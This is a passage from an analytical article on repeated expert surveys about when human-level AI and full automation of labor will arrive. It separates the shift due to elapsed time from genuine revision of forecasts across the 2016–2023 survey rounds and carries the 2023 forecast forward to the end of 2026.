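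*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* cites the statisticians Lindley, Genest and Zidek, who questioned whether any of this is a defect. They argued that a pooled distribution is nobody's belief, so it need not behave as one person's would. This seems right for survey averages. It is also a reason to update each respondent's forecast separately, since the respondents are the ones who hold beliefs and can change them.

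Someone who has only the published curve can't do that, but can still put limits on the answer. No person's carried-forward curve lies above her old one, so the average of these curves can't lie above the old average. For a fixed group, non-arrival alone therefore still can't make the pooled median earlier. The upper limit assumes that people who gave the elapsed years the most probability still expect the AI soonest after updating, which is usually true. In that case, updating the published curve gives a later date than updating each person's curve would. The shift due to elapsed time in a repeated poll then lies between zero and the shift calculated from the published curve. In the example, these limits are zero and 30 years, and the true shift is five years.

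The gap between the limits could be wide for the ESPAI, whose respondents disagree a great deal. Adamczewski found that, of the 2023 survey respondents who estimated the chance of full automation by 2048, a quarter put it below 1% and another quarter put it above 60%.

AI Impacts has published the anonymized answers, so an analyst could update each respondent's forecast separately. The carried-forward forecast is undefined for respondents who had been certain that the AI would arrive by a date that has passed, because the formula divides by zero. A smooth fitted curve hides this problem by leaving a small probability on later dates, but the respondents never stated how that probability is distributed.

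### From three answers to a curve

The ESPAI analysts fit a gamma distribution to each respondent's three probabilities by least squares, choosing the two parameters that minimize the sum of the squared differences between those probabilities and the curve's values at the same dates. AI Impacts describes the 2022 average of these curves as an equal mixture of the individual distributions. This average is therefore the forecast of an imaginary reasoner who gives every respondent the same chance of being right.

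A curve with two parameters can pass exactly through two points but generally not through three. Adamczewski found that where the gamma curve fits badly, it tends to match two answers closely and miss the third, which in the worst cases is always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, but the fitted probability was 99.98%. In another case the fitted odds at the 10% point were wrong by a factor of 13, so the fitted probability was either about 59% or less than 1%.

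Least squares allows this because it treats an error of five percentage points as equally serious everywhere on the curve. Moving from 94% to 99% cuts the chance of non-arrival from one in 17 to one in 100, which is a larger change of opinion than moving from 50% to 55%. Adamczewski recommends log loss instead, which penalizes errors near 0% and 100% more heavily. In an informal comparison, least squares gave extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the data.

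Errors at the 10% point can change a carried-forward median a lot, while those at the 90% point have little effect. The survey rounds are only a few years apart, so F(s), the probability assigned to the elapsed years, comes from the earliest part of the curve. The published 2023 curve for HLMI reaches 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. If it flattens steadily between 2031 and 2110, each extra percentage point of F(s) makes the carried-forward median three months to a year later. If the fits for 15% of respondents each put ten percentage points too much on the elapsed years, the pooled F(s) would be 1.5 points too high and the median would be five months to a year and a half too late.

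The real error is probably smaller, because misfits in opposite directions cancel. Adamczewski found that changing the measure of error, or replacing the gamma with curves that pass through all three points, hardly altered the pooled result. But that finding applies to the average, and an analyst who updates respondents one at a time relies on the early part of every individual curve, including those that fit poorly.

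### What the 2024 reanalysis changed

Adamczewski used flexible curves and medians, and pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers, resampling the smaller FAOL group so that both questions counted equally. Together, these choices moved the 20% and 80% dates as well as the 50% date.

| Version of the 2023 results | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
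| FAOL, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

These figures are Adamczewski's. The 50% date for FAOL is six years earlier than the 2116 that Grace and colleagues published, a small difference compared with the others in the table.

Adamczewski is highly confident that the flexible curves are an improvement, though they have little effect on the results. Median aggregation has a large effect, but his confidence that it is better is "very low". He chose it because it gives the same curve whether one takes the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability. Averaging years would not have worked because a few enormous answers dominate the mean. Respondents' median answer for the number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI was 20, while the mean was about 1,310.

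The argument for pooling the two questions is that they cover nearly the same thing and that readers choose between them. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of these gave only the HLMI date, and none gave only the much later FAOL date. The argument against pooling is that respondents were never asked the combined question, and the gap of nearly seven decades between the HLMI and FAOL dates suggests that they did not treat the two as equivalent. Adamczewski reports moderate confidence in pooling them.

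For the elapsed-time calculation, the most important difference is in the early years. Carrying the 2023 forecast forward to 2031 means removing 20% of the probability under the published HLMI version, but less under the reanalyzed curve, which does not reach 20% until 2048. Some of this difference is due to the FAOL answers, but using the median instead of the mean also lowers early probability on its own. A minority who expect HLMI very soon can raise the mean for the next few years even though the median respondent gives those years little chance.

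The median is also less sensitive to the order of operations. If a third forecaster with a constant 5% hazard joins the invented pair, her probability is the middle one at every date, both before and after updating, so the group median is her curve. That curve shifts five years later under either order. Real respondents' curves cross one another, so in a survey the two orders would not give exactly the same result.

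### Asking for a year or a probability

For each question, ESPAI respondents either name years for fixed probabilities or name probabilities for fixed years, which for HLMI are 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. A person with consistent beliefs would describe the same curve either way, but in 2023 the fixed-years group put the 50% point 34 years away, while the fixed-probabilities group put it 17 years away.

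The raw answers that Adamczewski reports show the same pattern. Respondents who were asked when there would be a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median of 20 years. Those who were instead asked for the probability of HLMI within a given number of years gave a median of 30% for 20 years, and reached 50% only for 40 years. Since the survey assigns the question versions at random, the wording must account for nearly all of this gap.

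The effect appears consistently in this line of research. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports it among AI experts and paid online workers, in the 2016 survey and in the preparation for it, but says nobody knows which version gives more reliable answers. In the 2019 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* found that timelines were 57% shorter with fixed probabilities.

The version of the question also affects how well an analyst can carry an answer forward. A respondent who gave the median reply to every fixed-probabilities question put 10% at five years, 50% at 20 and 90% at 50. If five years pass without arrival, her new median is the date to which she originally gave 55%. That date lies between two of her stated points, about 24 years after the original survey if she spread the probability evenly between them. A respondent who gave the median fixed-years replies stated 10%, 30% and 50% for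 the three spans. Her old median was the last point she stated, so her new one lies beyond it, and its date depends entirely on the fitted curve.

The calendar years in the fixed-years HLMI question shift with each round, and none appeared twice in the first three, so analysts need fitted curves to compare any two of those rounds. Comparing the percentages directly would be misleading. A respondent with a constant 2% annual hazard would always give a 33% chance of HLMI within 20 years, even though her probability of HLMI by 2036 would fall from 33% in 2016 to 25% in 2022.

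If each round splits its respondents evenly between the two versions and the framing effect stays the same size, the effect mostly cancels out in the change between the rounds' forecasts. In 2023 the split was 875 to 837. A stricter check is to compare only people who answered the same version. Grace and colleagues did this for the fixed-probabilities groups of 2022 and 2023 and found that the time to a 50% chance of HLMI had shortened by about 12 years, with a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 17.

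### What else enters the revision part

When a survey questions new people each time, the revision part also includes the effects of turnover, sampling error, and changes in wording and method. An analyst can estimate the largest shift each could have caused. If the revision part is larger than the sum of these shifts, respondents' views have probably moved in its direction.

In economics, Capistrán and Timmermann's *Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts* (2008) found that forecasters joining and leaving a survey can greatly affect how well its combined forecasts perform. One of their remedies is to estimate the missing forecasts statistically, but this requires people who appear in several rounds, and the ESPAI has few of them.

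Comparing subgroups within one round gives a usable limit on how much adding venues moved the pooled dates. Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the old venues and those added in 2023 differed by a quarter of a year on the 50% date for HLMI and by 6.3 years on FAOL. About 42% of the sample had published only in the new venues. Multiplying the differences by that share suggests that the added venues moved the pooled dates by about 0.1 years for HLMI and 2.6 years for FAOL. This assumes the pooled date moves in proportion to the mix of respondents, which is only roughly true of medians.

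The same method works for region. In 2023, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. With a gap of that size, even going from a sample with no such respondents to one made up entirely of them could not produce the 13-year drop between 2022 and 2023. The comparison between 2016 and 2022 is less secure, because the pooled date moved by only one year. The 2016 gap between respondents educated in Asia and in North America was 44 years, so moving a tenth of the sample from one group to the other could shift the pooled date by about four years.

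A constant bias distorts a comparison between rounds less than it distorts the forecasts themselves. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. If this happens equally in each round, every date will be too early, but the change between rounds may still be about right. These checks also cover only the characteristics that analysts measured. Reinterviewing the same people removes the effect of turnover more directly, provided the people who drop out resemble those who stay.

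The best way to measure the effect of a new wording is to give the old and new versions to random halves of the same sample. Grace and colleagues did this in 2023 for a question on AI safety research, adding an example to the version one half received. The answers did not differ detectably, so they combined the halves. The 2019 survey did not randomly assign its new definition of human-level AI, which required machines to beat the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. New respondents received this definition and recontacted ones received the 2016 wording, so any difference between the groups could come from the wording or from the people.

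Applying the same method to the answers from both rounds removes differences caused by the method. The choice of method can reverse the direction of a small change. The 2016 survey published a 50% date of 2061, and *Forecasting AI Progress* reported 2060 for new respondents in 2019, which looks like a shift of one year earlier. But the 2019 analysts had fitted gamma curves and taken the median of each parameter across respondents. When they reanalyzed the 2016 answers in the same way, the 2016 date became 2058, so the shift was two years later instead.

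The 2024 reanalysis could lead to a larger error of the same kind. Comparing Adamczewski's 2073 with the 2060 published from the 2022 survey would suggest that researchers now expected human-level AI thirteen years later, when the published HLMI dates actually moved thirteen years earlier. AI Impacts plans to use Adamczewski's code for future rounds, and it will have to rerun the earlier rounds with the same settings before anyone can measure revisions between the old rounds and the new ones.

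## Surveys of AI researchers on human-level AI since 2016

AI Impacts and its collaborators have published three rounds of the ESPAI. In 2016 and 2022 they invited authors from NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine learning conferences. The 2022 survey went to a random half of the previous year's authors, because the team was sharing its email list with another survey. In 2023 the team added ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and wrote to every author it could find, which gave it 18,459 working addresses. In a pilot, AI Impacts offered one group $50 and another group nothing. The payment raised the response rate, so the team then offered it to everyone.

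| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey period | 2016 | 12 June to 3 August | 5 to 24 October |
| Venues | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | above 15% | 17% | 15% |
| Answers on HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| 10% chance of HLMI by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Answers on FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |
| 10% chance of FAOL by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
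| 50% chance of FAOL by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The forecast dates come from an appendix where Grace and colleagues list them side by side, though their main text gives 2136 for the 2016 FAOL median. Their 2016 answer counts include some answers that later data cleaning would have removed. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says only that the 2016 response rate was somewhat higher than the 2023 rate.

None of these publications separates elapsed time from revision. The carried-forward dates below are new calculations from the published points. Most are ranges because they depend on the shape of the curve between those points.

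### From 2016 to 2022

The 2016 forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45. Six of those years had passed by the 2022 round. If the first 10% was spread evenly over the nine years, 6.7% of the probability fell before mid-2022. A gamma curve through the two published points starts a little more slowly and gives 6.3%, and 5% is a reasonable low estimate. Someone who held the 2016 view and saw no HLMI by 2022 therefore had to discard 5% to 7% of their original probability.

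Her new median is the date at which the old curve reaches about 53%. Between its 10% and 50% dates, that curve climbs by an average of 1.1 percentage points a year. It is probably flatter around the median, as the 2023 curve is, so 0.6 points a year is a sensible low estimate. At these rates, the curve reaches that level two to six years after 2061, so the carried-forward median is between 2063 and 2067. The 2022 respondents gave 2060 for HLMI, which is three to seven years earlier than the 2016 forecast implied, although the published date had moved by only one year. The gamma curve gives a revision of about five years.

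Elapsed time alone can account for the whole move in the 10% date, from 2025 to 2029, so the later date need not reflect growing doubt about early arrival. The carried-forward 10% date is where the 2016 curve reaches about 15%, between 2028 and 2030. The 2022 respondents seem to have had much the same view of the near term as the 2016 respondents, and to have been more optimistic only about the middle of the century.

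The result for the median is less secure than the one for the 10% date. These calculations treat the pooled curve as one person's forecast, which tends to overstate the effect of elapsed time on a repeated poll. The effect on the median could in principle be zero, which would leave a revision of one year, but only if all the probability on 2016 to 2022 came from people who were already certain of HLMI by 2061. Some of it surely came from people with more spread-out views. The 10% date is less affected because a forecast made in 2022 has to start from zero probability in that year, however the analyst pools the answers.

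Other influences on the median are as large as the revision itself. A modest change in the regional mix of respondents could have moved the pooled date by about four years. Grace and colleagues first published the 2022 median as 2059, but small changes to their code and data cleaning moved it to 2060. That correction was as large as the whole published change since 2016. Between 2016 and 2022, the date researchers expected most likely moved several years earlier, but the data would also fit a much smaller change.

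### From 2022 to 2023

Elapsed time matters far less between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, an interval AI Impacts describes as "an eventful fourteen months". The 2022 forecast reached 10% after seven years, so it put between 1% and 2% on those months. Removing this probability, because human-level AI did not arrive, moves the median later by between five months and a little over a year. The 2023 median of 2047 is 13 to 14 years earlier than this adjusted median of about 2061, so the published drop of 13 years slightly understates the change. Non-arrival can't explain any of the drop, since it moves the median later.

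| HLMI forecast | Earlier date | Carried forward | Later date | Revision part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 2016 to 2022 | 2025 | 2028 to 2030 | 2029 | about none |
| 50%, 2016 to 2022 | 2061 | 2063 to 2067 | 2060 | 3 to 7 years earlier |
| 10%, 2022 to 2023 | 2029 | about 2030 | 2027 | about 3 years earlier |
| 50%, 2022 to 2023 | 2060 | about 2061 | 2047 | 13 to 14 years earlier |
| 10%, 2016 to 2023 | 2025 | 2029 to 2032 | 2027 | 2 to 5 years earlier |
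| 50%, 2016 to 2023 | 2061 | 2064 to 2068 | 2047 | 17 to 21 years earlier |

Grace and colleagues point out that the 2023 respondents gave an earlier 50% date for HLMI than the 2016 respondents but a later 10% date. Once the 2016 forecast is carried forward to 2023, both dates show a revision toward earlier arrival. The 10% date moved two years later, but it should have moved at least four years later if respondents had learned only that HLMI had not arrived.

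The drop between 2022 and 2023 can also be stated as a change in the probability of HLMI by 2047. A straight line between the two published points of the 2022 curve gives 33%, though the actual curve probably ran a little above that line, since such curves tend to flatten as they rise. The 2023 figure was 50%, so the probability rose by roughly 12 to 17 points. The update was just under one point larger than this rise, because the months that passed without HLMI would on their own have slightly lowered the probability.

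### Why full automation of labor is harder to split

The median forecast for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier by 2023. The size of these shifts comes mostly from the shape of the cumulative probability curve rather than from large changes in researchers' views.

The 2016 FAOL forecast gave a 10% chance within 20 years, which implies about 3% for the six years before the 2022 round. The carried-forward median is the date at which the old curve reaches 51.5%, which depends almost entirely on the curve's slope just past its original median. Before that median, the curve rose by an average of 0.4 points a year. At that rate, the carried-forward median would be about four years later than the original. But FAOL curves can be extremely flat past the median. In Adamczewski's reproduction of the 2023 results, the curve passes 50% in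 2110 and does not reach 80% until 2843, an average rise of 0.04 points a year. If the 2016 curve had been that flat, the median would have moved 37 years later.

The carried-forward median could therefore be anywhere from 2142 to 2175. The 2164 that respondents gave in 2022 lies inside that range, so the calculation can't establish whether they had revised toward earlier or later dates. A revision toward later dates is more likely, because the curve must be steeper just after its median than it is on average over the following seven centuries. This conclusion is weak because there were only 97 answers in 2016 and 202 in 2022.

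Respondents who think FAOL will never happen, or not for thousands of years, are a large part of why the pooled curve has a flat stretch. If a tenth of the sample gives it no chance for thousands of years, the curve reaches 50% only when everyone else averages 56%, and by then it may be climbing very slowly. For 2022, the analysts entered "never" as the largest number of years anyone else had given. For 2023, they entered it as 100 million years and found the results hardly depended on the exact number. The share of people who give such answers matters more, and in a sample of one or two hundred it can vary a good deal by chance.

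Respondents may also have had different events in mind. Based on their question testing, Grace and colleagues suspect that some people read FAOL as requiring society to adopt the machines, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. Others may have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as involving physical work. The formula conditions on a single event not having happened yet, but a pooled curve that mixes these readings does not describe a single event.

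Elapsed time again explains almost none of the change in the FAOL forecast between 2022 and 2023. The 2022 forecast gave FAOL about a 0.4% chance of arriving in the fourteen months between the surveys, so its non-arrival alone would have moved the median between half a year and five years later. The published median instead moved 48 years earlier, so the genuine revision was somewhat larger than 48 years. A straight line between the published 2022 points gives FAOL a 33% chance by 2116 and HLMI the same chance by 2047. A year later, both probabilities had risen to 50%. Respondents to the two questions therefore appear to have changed their minds by about the same amount, and the FAOL date moved almost four times as far because its curve is much flatter.

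### Other explanations for the 2023 drop

Grace and colleagues checked several ways in which the 2023 date could have dropped without a change of opinion.

To rule out chance, they ran Yuen's test, which compares the averages of two groups after discarding the most extreme answers at both ends. This suits a survey in which a few respondents name millions of years. For the 12-year drop among respondents who had named years for fixed probabilities, the test gave p = .0001, so a gap this large would be very unlikely if opinion had stayed the same. The test compares waiting times rather than dates, so the later starting point alone could account for up to fourteen months of the gap. Subtracting all fourteen months leaves a drop of about 11 years, with a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 16.

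The FAOL result is weaker. The difference was 37.5 years, but the interval ran from 13 to 62 years and the p-value was .0052. The paper applies the same test to 39 milestones, so a few small p-values will occur by chance. A strict correction would require a p-value below about .0013, a threshold the HLMI result meets but the FAOL result does not.

Respondents from the old and new venues gave almost the same HLMI dates, so the expansion from two venues to six probably doesn't explain the drop. Because this comparison is within the 2023 round, it can't show whether researchers who published at the two original conferences in 2022 resembled those who had published there in 2021, and the field was growing quickly. But newcomers could account for the whole drop only if they expected HLMI far sooner than their colleagues, and forecasts in 2023 were not significantly related to how long respondents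 had worked in the field.

Question framing can't explain the drop either. Even the 2023 respondents who received the question version that yields later dates had a median forecast of 2057, which is earlier than the 2022 forecast for both versions combined. The effect of changing the questions' order and flow is harder to judge from the published checks.

The lower completion rate in 2022 does not appear to have removed people with a particular view from that year's forecast. Only 73% of respondents finished the survey in 2022, compared with 95% in 2023, but the rate of usable answers to either the HLMI or the FAOL question was 90% in both years (663 of 738 respondents in 2022, and 2,488 answers from 2,778 respondents in 2023).

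Non-response is the most serious of these problems, because about five in six invitees did not take part in each round. For 2023, the team looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average invitee, and people in Asia 84% as likely. Most of these characteristics were not significantly associated with HLMI forecasts. The exception was an undergraduate education in Asia, which was associated with earlier dates, so a fully representative sample would probably have given a date slightly before 2047.

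The survey team published no such comparison for 2022, and a change in who responded could be mistaken for a change in researchers' views. After a year of headlines about AI, people excited by the subject may have been more willing to respond. The invitation limited this effect by describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive.

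That figure puts a rough upper limit on one version of the worry. Suppose that none of these enthusiasts had taken part in 2022 and that all of them were certain of HLMI by 2047. Without them, the 2023 respondents would have given HLMI a 46% chance by that year instead of 50%. That four-point difference is at most about a third of the 12-to-17-point rise in the probability. The limit doesn't cover people who stay away for subtler reasons. In 2024 AI Impacts added a link where people who declined could explain why, but tens of thousands of invitations produced only 12 replies. Two of these came from people who wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research.

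These checks make it unlikely that the drop is an artifact. The venues account for about a month of it, sampling error could change it by a few years in either direction, and a shift in who responded could perhaps explain a few more. Researchers at these venues very probably did expect HLMI about a decade sooner in October 2023 than their counterparts had in the summer of 2022.

### What happened between the two rounds

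The 2022 survey closed almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the time the next survey opened, OpenAI had also released GPT-4, Google had released Bard, Microsoft had added a chatbot to Bing, and Anthropic had released the first two versions of Claude. In widely publicized open letters, the Future of Life Institute had called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and the Center for AI Safety had compared the risk of extinction from AI to that from pandemics and nuclear war. Governments in the United States, Britain and the European Union had begun to discuss regulation.

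The new systems probably caused most of the change in forecasts, but the survey can't confirm this. One round ran before all of these events and another after them, each for less than two months, so no respondent answered between the release of ChatGPT and the publication of the letters. A researcher who had tested GPT-4 and been impressed would give the same kind of answer as one who had only noticed that respected colleagues were alarmed, and those colleagues' opinions may rest on the same technical evidence or on very little.

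Each round asked researchers whether progress in their own area had been faster in the first or the second half of their time working in it. In 2016, 67% chose the second half, compared with 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023. The median respondent had worked in the area for five years, so for many of those who answered in 2023 the second half began in about 2021. If a sense of sudden acceleration in their own areas had driven the 2023 forecasts, the figure would probably have risen more since 2022, and would certainly have been higher than in 2016. Respondents may have been impressed by progress in large language models generally, rather than in the areas most of them worked in.

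Researchers also did not become more inclined to expect AI to speed up its own development. In both 2022 and 2023, the survey described an argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this an even chance of being broadly right in both years. The median estimates of how quickly HLMI would lead to faster technological change, or to machines vastly better than humans, also stayed the same. These questions concern what happens after HLMI, so respondents may still have come to believe that AI would help researchers reach it. But the unchanged answers suggest that the drop wasn't part of a general increase in respondents' willingness to predict dramatic outcomes.

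The size of the revision doesn't show that the 2022 respondents had been careless, either. A coherent forecaster who gave HLMI by 2047 a 35% probability in 2022 could have expected, with up to 70% probability, that her estimate would reach 50% by the next round. She might have already thought that a convincing general-purpose chatbot would be strong evidence for early arrival, but been unsure when one would appear. To separate this case from a real change in how researchers reason, the 2022 survey would have needed a question about what they would conclude if such a system appeared within a year.

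### A baseline for the end of 2026

The 2023 forecast is now more than three years old, but writers still quote it as the researchers' current view. Sarma and colleagues, for instance, used its date of 2047 in April 2026. Even someone who agreed with the forecast in October 2023 and has since learned only that HLMI has not arrived should no longer give that date.

The published curve reaches 10% in 2027, four years after the survey. Slightly over three of those years will have passed by the end of 2026, so about 8% of the probability falls before then. The table excludes that 8% and rescales the rest, using the 20% and 80% points from Adamczewski's reproduction of the curve.

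| HLMI forecast | As given in October 2023 | Carried forward to the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% date | 2027 | about 2030 |
| 20% date | 2031 | about 2034 |
| 50% date | 2047 | 2049 to 2055 |
| Probability by 2031 | 20% | 13% |
| Probability by 2047 | 50% | 46% |
| Probability by 2110 | 80% | 78% |

The range for the median comes from the slope of the curve, which averages 1.9 percentage points a year between 2031 and 2047 and 0.5 between 2047 and 2110. A smooth curve through the published points gives a median of about 2051. That is 24 years from the end of 2026, and the 2023 median was also 24 years away at the time of the survey. If a new survey finds that researchers still think HLMI is 24 years off, they will have changed their forecasts little beyond the effect of elapsed time.

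For a repeated poll, the true elapsed-time effect probably lies between zero and the effect shown. So if a survey taken now used the same questions and methods, a median before 2047 would mean that researchers had revised toward earlier arrival, whatever the details of the pooling, and a median after about 2055 would mean that they had revised toward later arrival. If the median fell between those dates, an analyst would have to rework the individual answers. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced open-source code for this.

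For full automation of labor (FAOL), the probability by a fixed year is a much better measure of the elapsed-time effect than the median year. The 2023 forecast put only about 2% of its probability before the end of 2026, and removing that 2% lowers the chance of FAOL by 2116 from 50% to 49%. The same change could move the median later by two years or by nearly thirty, depending on how flat the probability curve is.

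The baseline also depends on the method of analysis. Carrying Adamczewski's date of 2073 forward to the end of 2026 moves it only about a year, to 2074, because his curve puts so little probability on the early years. Analysts should compare a new result from his method with 2074, not 2051.

The obvious test of this baseline is the fourth round of the ESPAI, which AI Impacts ran in 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the ESPAI, said in July 2025 that the results should be out soon, in reply to a forum post asking for recent surveys (AlexChalk, 2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*). In mid-2026 the AI Impacts page on the survey's methods still listed the results as "coming soon", so there is no published 2024 date to split into elapsed time and genuine updating.

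When the 2024 results appear, they can be compared with the 2023 forecast carried forward to 2024. The 2023 forecast gave about a 2.5% chance of human-level AI arriving in the roughly one year between the two rounds, so its carried-forward median is between 2048 and 2050. A 2024 median of 2047 or earlier would therefore be a further revision toward early arrival. The 2024 forecast will be at least two years old when it is published, so anyone using it as the current view will have to carry it forward as well.

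Other recent surveys of AI researchers are poor substitutes. According to AI Impacts, a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had 53% more respondents than the 2023 ESPAI, but only 4% of those invited replied. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Researchers could hold that policy view whether they expected HLMI in 2030 or in 2060.

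## Survey forecasts for specific AI tasks

The surveys also asked when AI would be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. Respondents expected many of these within a few years, and elapsed time affects such forecasts far more than it affects HLMI forecasts. The 2016 respondents put only 5% to 7% of their HLMI probability on the six years before the next ESPAI round. They put more than a third of their probability for AI beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds on the 3.3 years before the 2019 survey.

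The effect of elapsed time depends on its length relative to the wait the forecaster expected. If two forecast curves have the same shape but one spans ten times as many years, three years on the longer curve account for no more probability than four months on the shorter one. The carried-forward dates below are again new calculations from published figures.

### Angry Birds

*Forecasting AI Progress* gives a 50% date for Angry Birds of 2020.6 (about August 2020) for the 2016 respondents and 2022.8 for the 2019 respondents. The date moved 2.2 years later between surveys that were a little over three years apart.

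The simplest check uses the respondents' own answers. In 2016, 15 people gave years for fixed probabilities, and their median answers were two years for a 10% chance, four for 50% and seven for 90%. If the probability is spread evenly between those points, 37% of it falls in the roughly 3.35 years before the 2019 survey. Removing that 37% moves the median to the old 68.5% point, which is 5.4 years after the first survey and two years after the second. The median answer in 2019, from 19 people, was also two years.

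The published dates come from fitted curves, so the result depends on the shape of the curve. The 2016 curve reached 25% at 2019.1 and 75% at 2022.7. A gamma curve close to those points also loses 37% of its probability, and its median moves to 2022.0. Elapsed time then explains 1.4 years of the slip, and the remaining 0.8 years is a revision toward a later date. A constant hazard with the same 2020.6 median loses 43%, and its median moves by the full 3.35 years between surveys, to 2024.0. That would mean the 2019 respondents had revised their forecasts toward earlier arrival by more than a year. The gamma curve fits better, since a constant hazard would put the quartiles at about 2018.2 and 2024.8, well outside the published ones.

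However, those quartiles depend a good deal on the 2019 analysts' use of median curve parameters. When the analysts averaged the respondents' curves, as the ESPAI does, the 2016 median was 2019.4, with quartiles at 2017.3 and 2023.5. That date had passed before the 2019 survey opened, so the 2019 median had to be later unless respondents thought a machine could already win. Carrying the averaged curve forward gives about 2024, while the 2019 respondents gave 2021.7. Since updating an average tends to overstate the shift in a repeated poll, the two-year gap is an upper limit on the revision toward earlier arrival.

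The predicted dates could therefore have slipped this much without forecasters changing their minds. Only one of these interpretations leaves any revision toward later arrival, and that revision is small enough that a change in the question's wording could explain it.

### Atari

The median forecast for beating professional game testers at all Atari games moved earlier, from late 2033 in the 2016 survey to 2024 in the 2019 survey. The 2016 curve had put only about 2% of its probability on the years between the surveys, so non-arrival should have delayed the median by about three months. The revision toward earlier arrival is therefore between nine and ten years.

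Both methods show a revision toward earlier dates, but they differ on its size. With averaged curves, the published date fell from 2025.3 to 2023.0. But the averaged 2016 curve had about a quarter of its probability on the years that had since elapsed, and ruling out those years could have pushed its median to between 2030 and 2032. The revision is therefore between two and nine years. Among people who named years for fixed probabilities, the median wait for a 50% chance fell from ten years to four. Elapsed time alone would have reduced the wait to 7.3 years, so they had revised by a little over three years.

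In March 2020, about half a year after most of the 2019 answers, DeepMind announced Agent57, a system that beat the human benchmark on Atari games. The 2019 forecasts were much closer to the actual date than earlier forecasts, but still about four years too late.

### What moved between 2016 and 2019

The 2019 survey repeated 18 of the tasks from the 2016 survey. With the 2019 analysts' preferred method, the 50% date moved earlier for 13 tasks and later for five. Those five were the tasks that the 2016 respondents had expected soonest. The table shows them and three of the others.

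| Task | 2016 forecast | Probability used up | Carried forward | 2019 forecast | Revision part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win at Angry Birds | 2020.6 | 37% | 2022.0 | 2022.8 | 0.8 years later |
| Phone banking | 2022.4 | 19% | 2023.3 | 2025.9 | 2.6 years later |
| Fold laundry | 2024.1 | 12% | 2024.8 | 2026.2 | 1.4 years later |
| Translate text | 2024.4 | 12% | 2025.2 | 2025.5 | 0.3 years later |
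| Write a history essay | 2025.3 | 9% | 2025.9 | 2026.9 | 1.0 years later |
| Read text aloud like a voice actor | 2025.8 | 6% | 2026.2 | 2024.8 | 1.4 years earlier |
| Win at Atari | 2033.7 | 2% | 2033.9 | 2024.3 | 9.6 years earlier |
| Match the best in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2059.9 | 0.2% | 2060.0 | 2030.6 | 29.4 years earlier |

Elapsed time explains most of the slip for Angry Birds and translation, but only about a quarter of it for phone banking.

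The division between near and distant tasks may have other causes. Each task drew only a few dozen answers per round, so a task whose respondents happened to give unusually early dates in 2016 would tend to get later ones in 2019, and vice versa. The survey also changed the spans of years it offered to half the respondents, from 10, 20 and 50 years to one, five and ten. Shorter spans may have led people to think of nearer dates. They can't fully explain the change for distant tasks, because people who named years for fixed probabilities also gave nearer dates. For the Putnam contest, their median wait for a 50% chance fell from 35 years to 12.5.

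Few of these changes would be statistically significant on their own. *Forecasting AI Progress* found significant differences for only three tasks (Atari, the Putnam contest and sorting images of unfamiliar objects into classes), and only with one of its two measures of the distance between curves.

The count also depends on the method. With averaged curves, 11 of the 18 dates moved later and seven moved earlier. The count changes mainly because averaging puts many of the 2016 medians several years sooner, which leaves more room for them to move later. The dates for the most distant tasks still moved earlier.

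### What moved in 2022 and 2023

In the later ESPAI rounds, Grace and colleagues found that forecasts had moved later since 2016 for 15 of 18 tasks and earlier for three. The 2016 survey asked about 32 tasks, and the paper does not explain why it compares only 18. Taken alone, the count makes respondents look more pessimistic.

Elapsed time predicts roughly the same count, so 15 later dates and three earlier ones are poor evidence that researchers had become more doubtful. The 2019 analysts' averaged curves give 2016 survey dates for 18 tasks, all calculated with the ESPAI's method. Fourteen of the 50% dates fell before 2028, and two had passed before the 2023 survey began. A forecaster who thought the tasks were still undone had to move the overdue dates later, and most of the others would have moved by years even if the forecaster's views had not changed. Only three of the 18 dates were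 beyond 2045, where seven years of waiting should matter little.

Grace and colleagues report that between 2022 and 2023, forecast dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for 11, with an average move of 1.0 year earlier. Elapsed time alone should have moved every date later, since fourteen months had passed without the tasks being achieved. For a task about six years away, the expected shift is roughly a month if the curve has the gamma shape used for Angry Birds, and the full fourteen months if the hazard is constant. On those assumptions, respondents revised their forecasts toward earlier arrival by an average of between 1.1 and 2.2 years. Some of the 11 tasks that moved later may have moved by less than the shift expected from elapsed time, in which case respondents had become more optimistic about those too.

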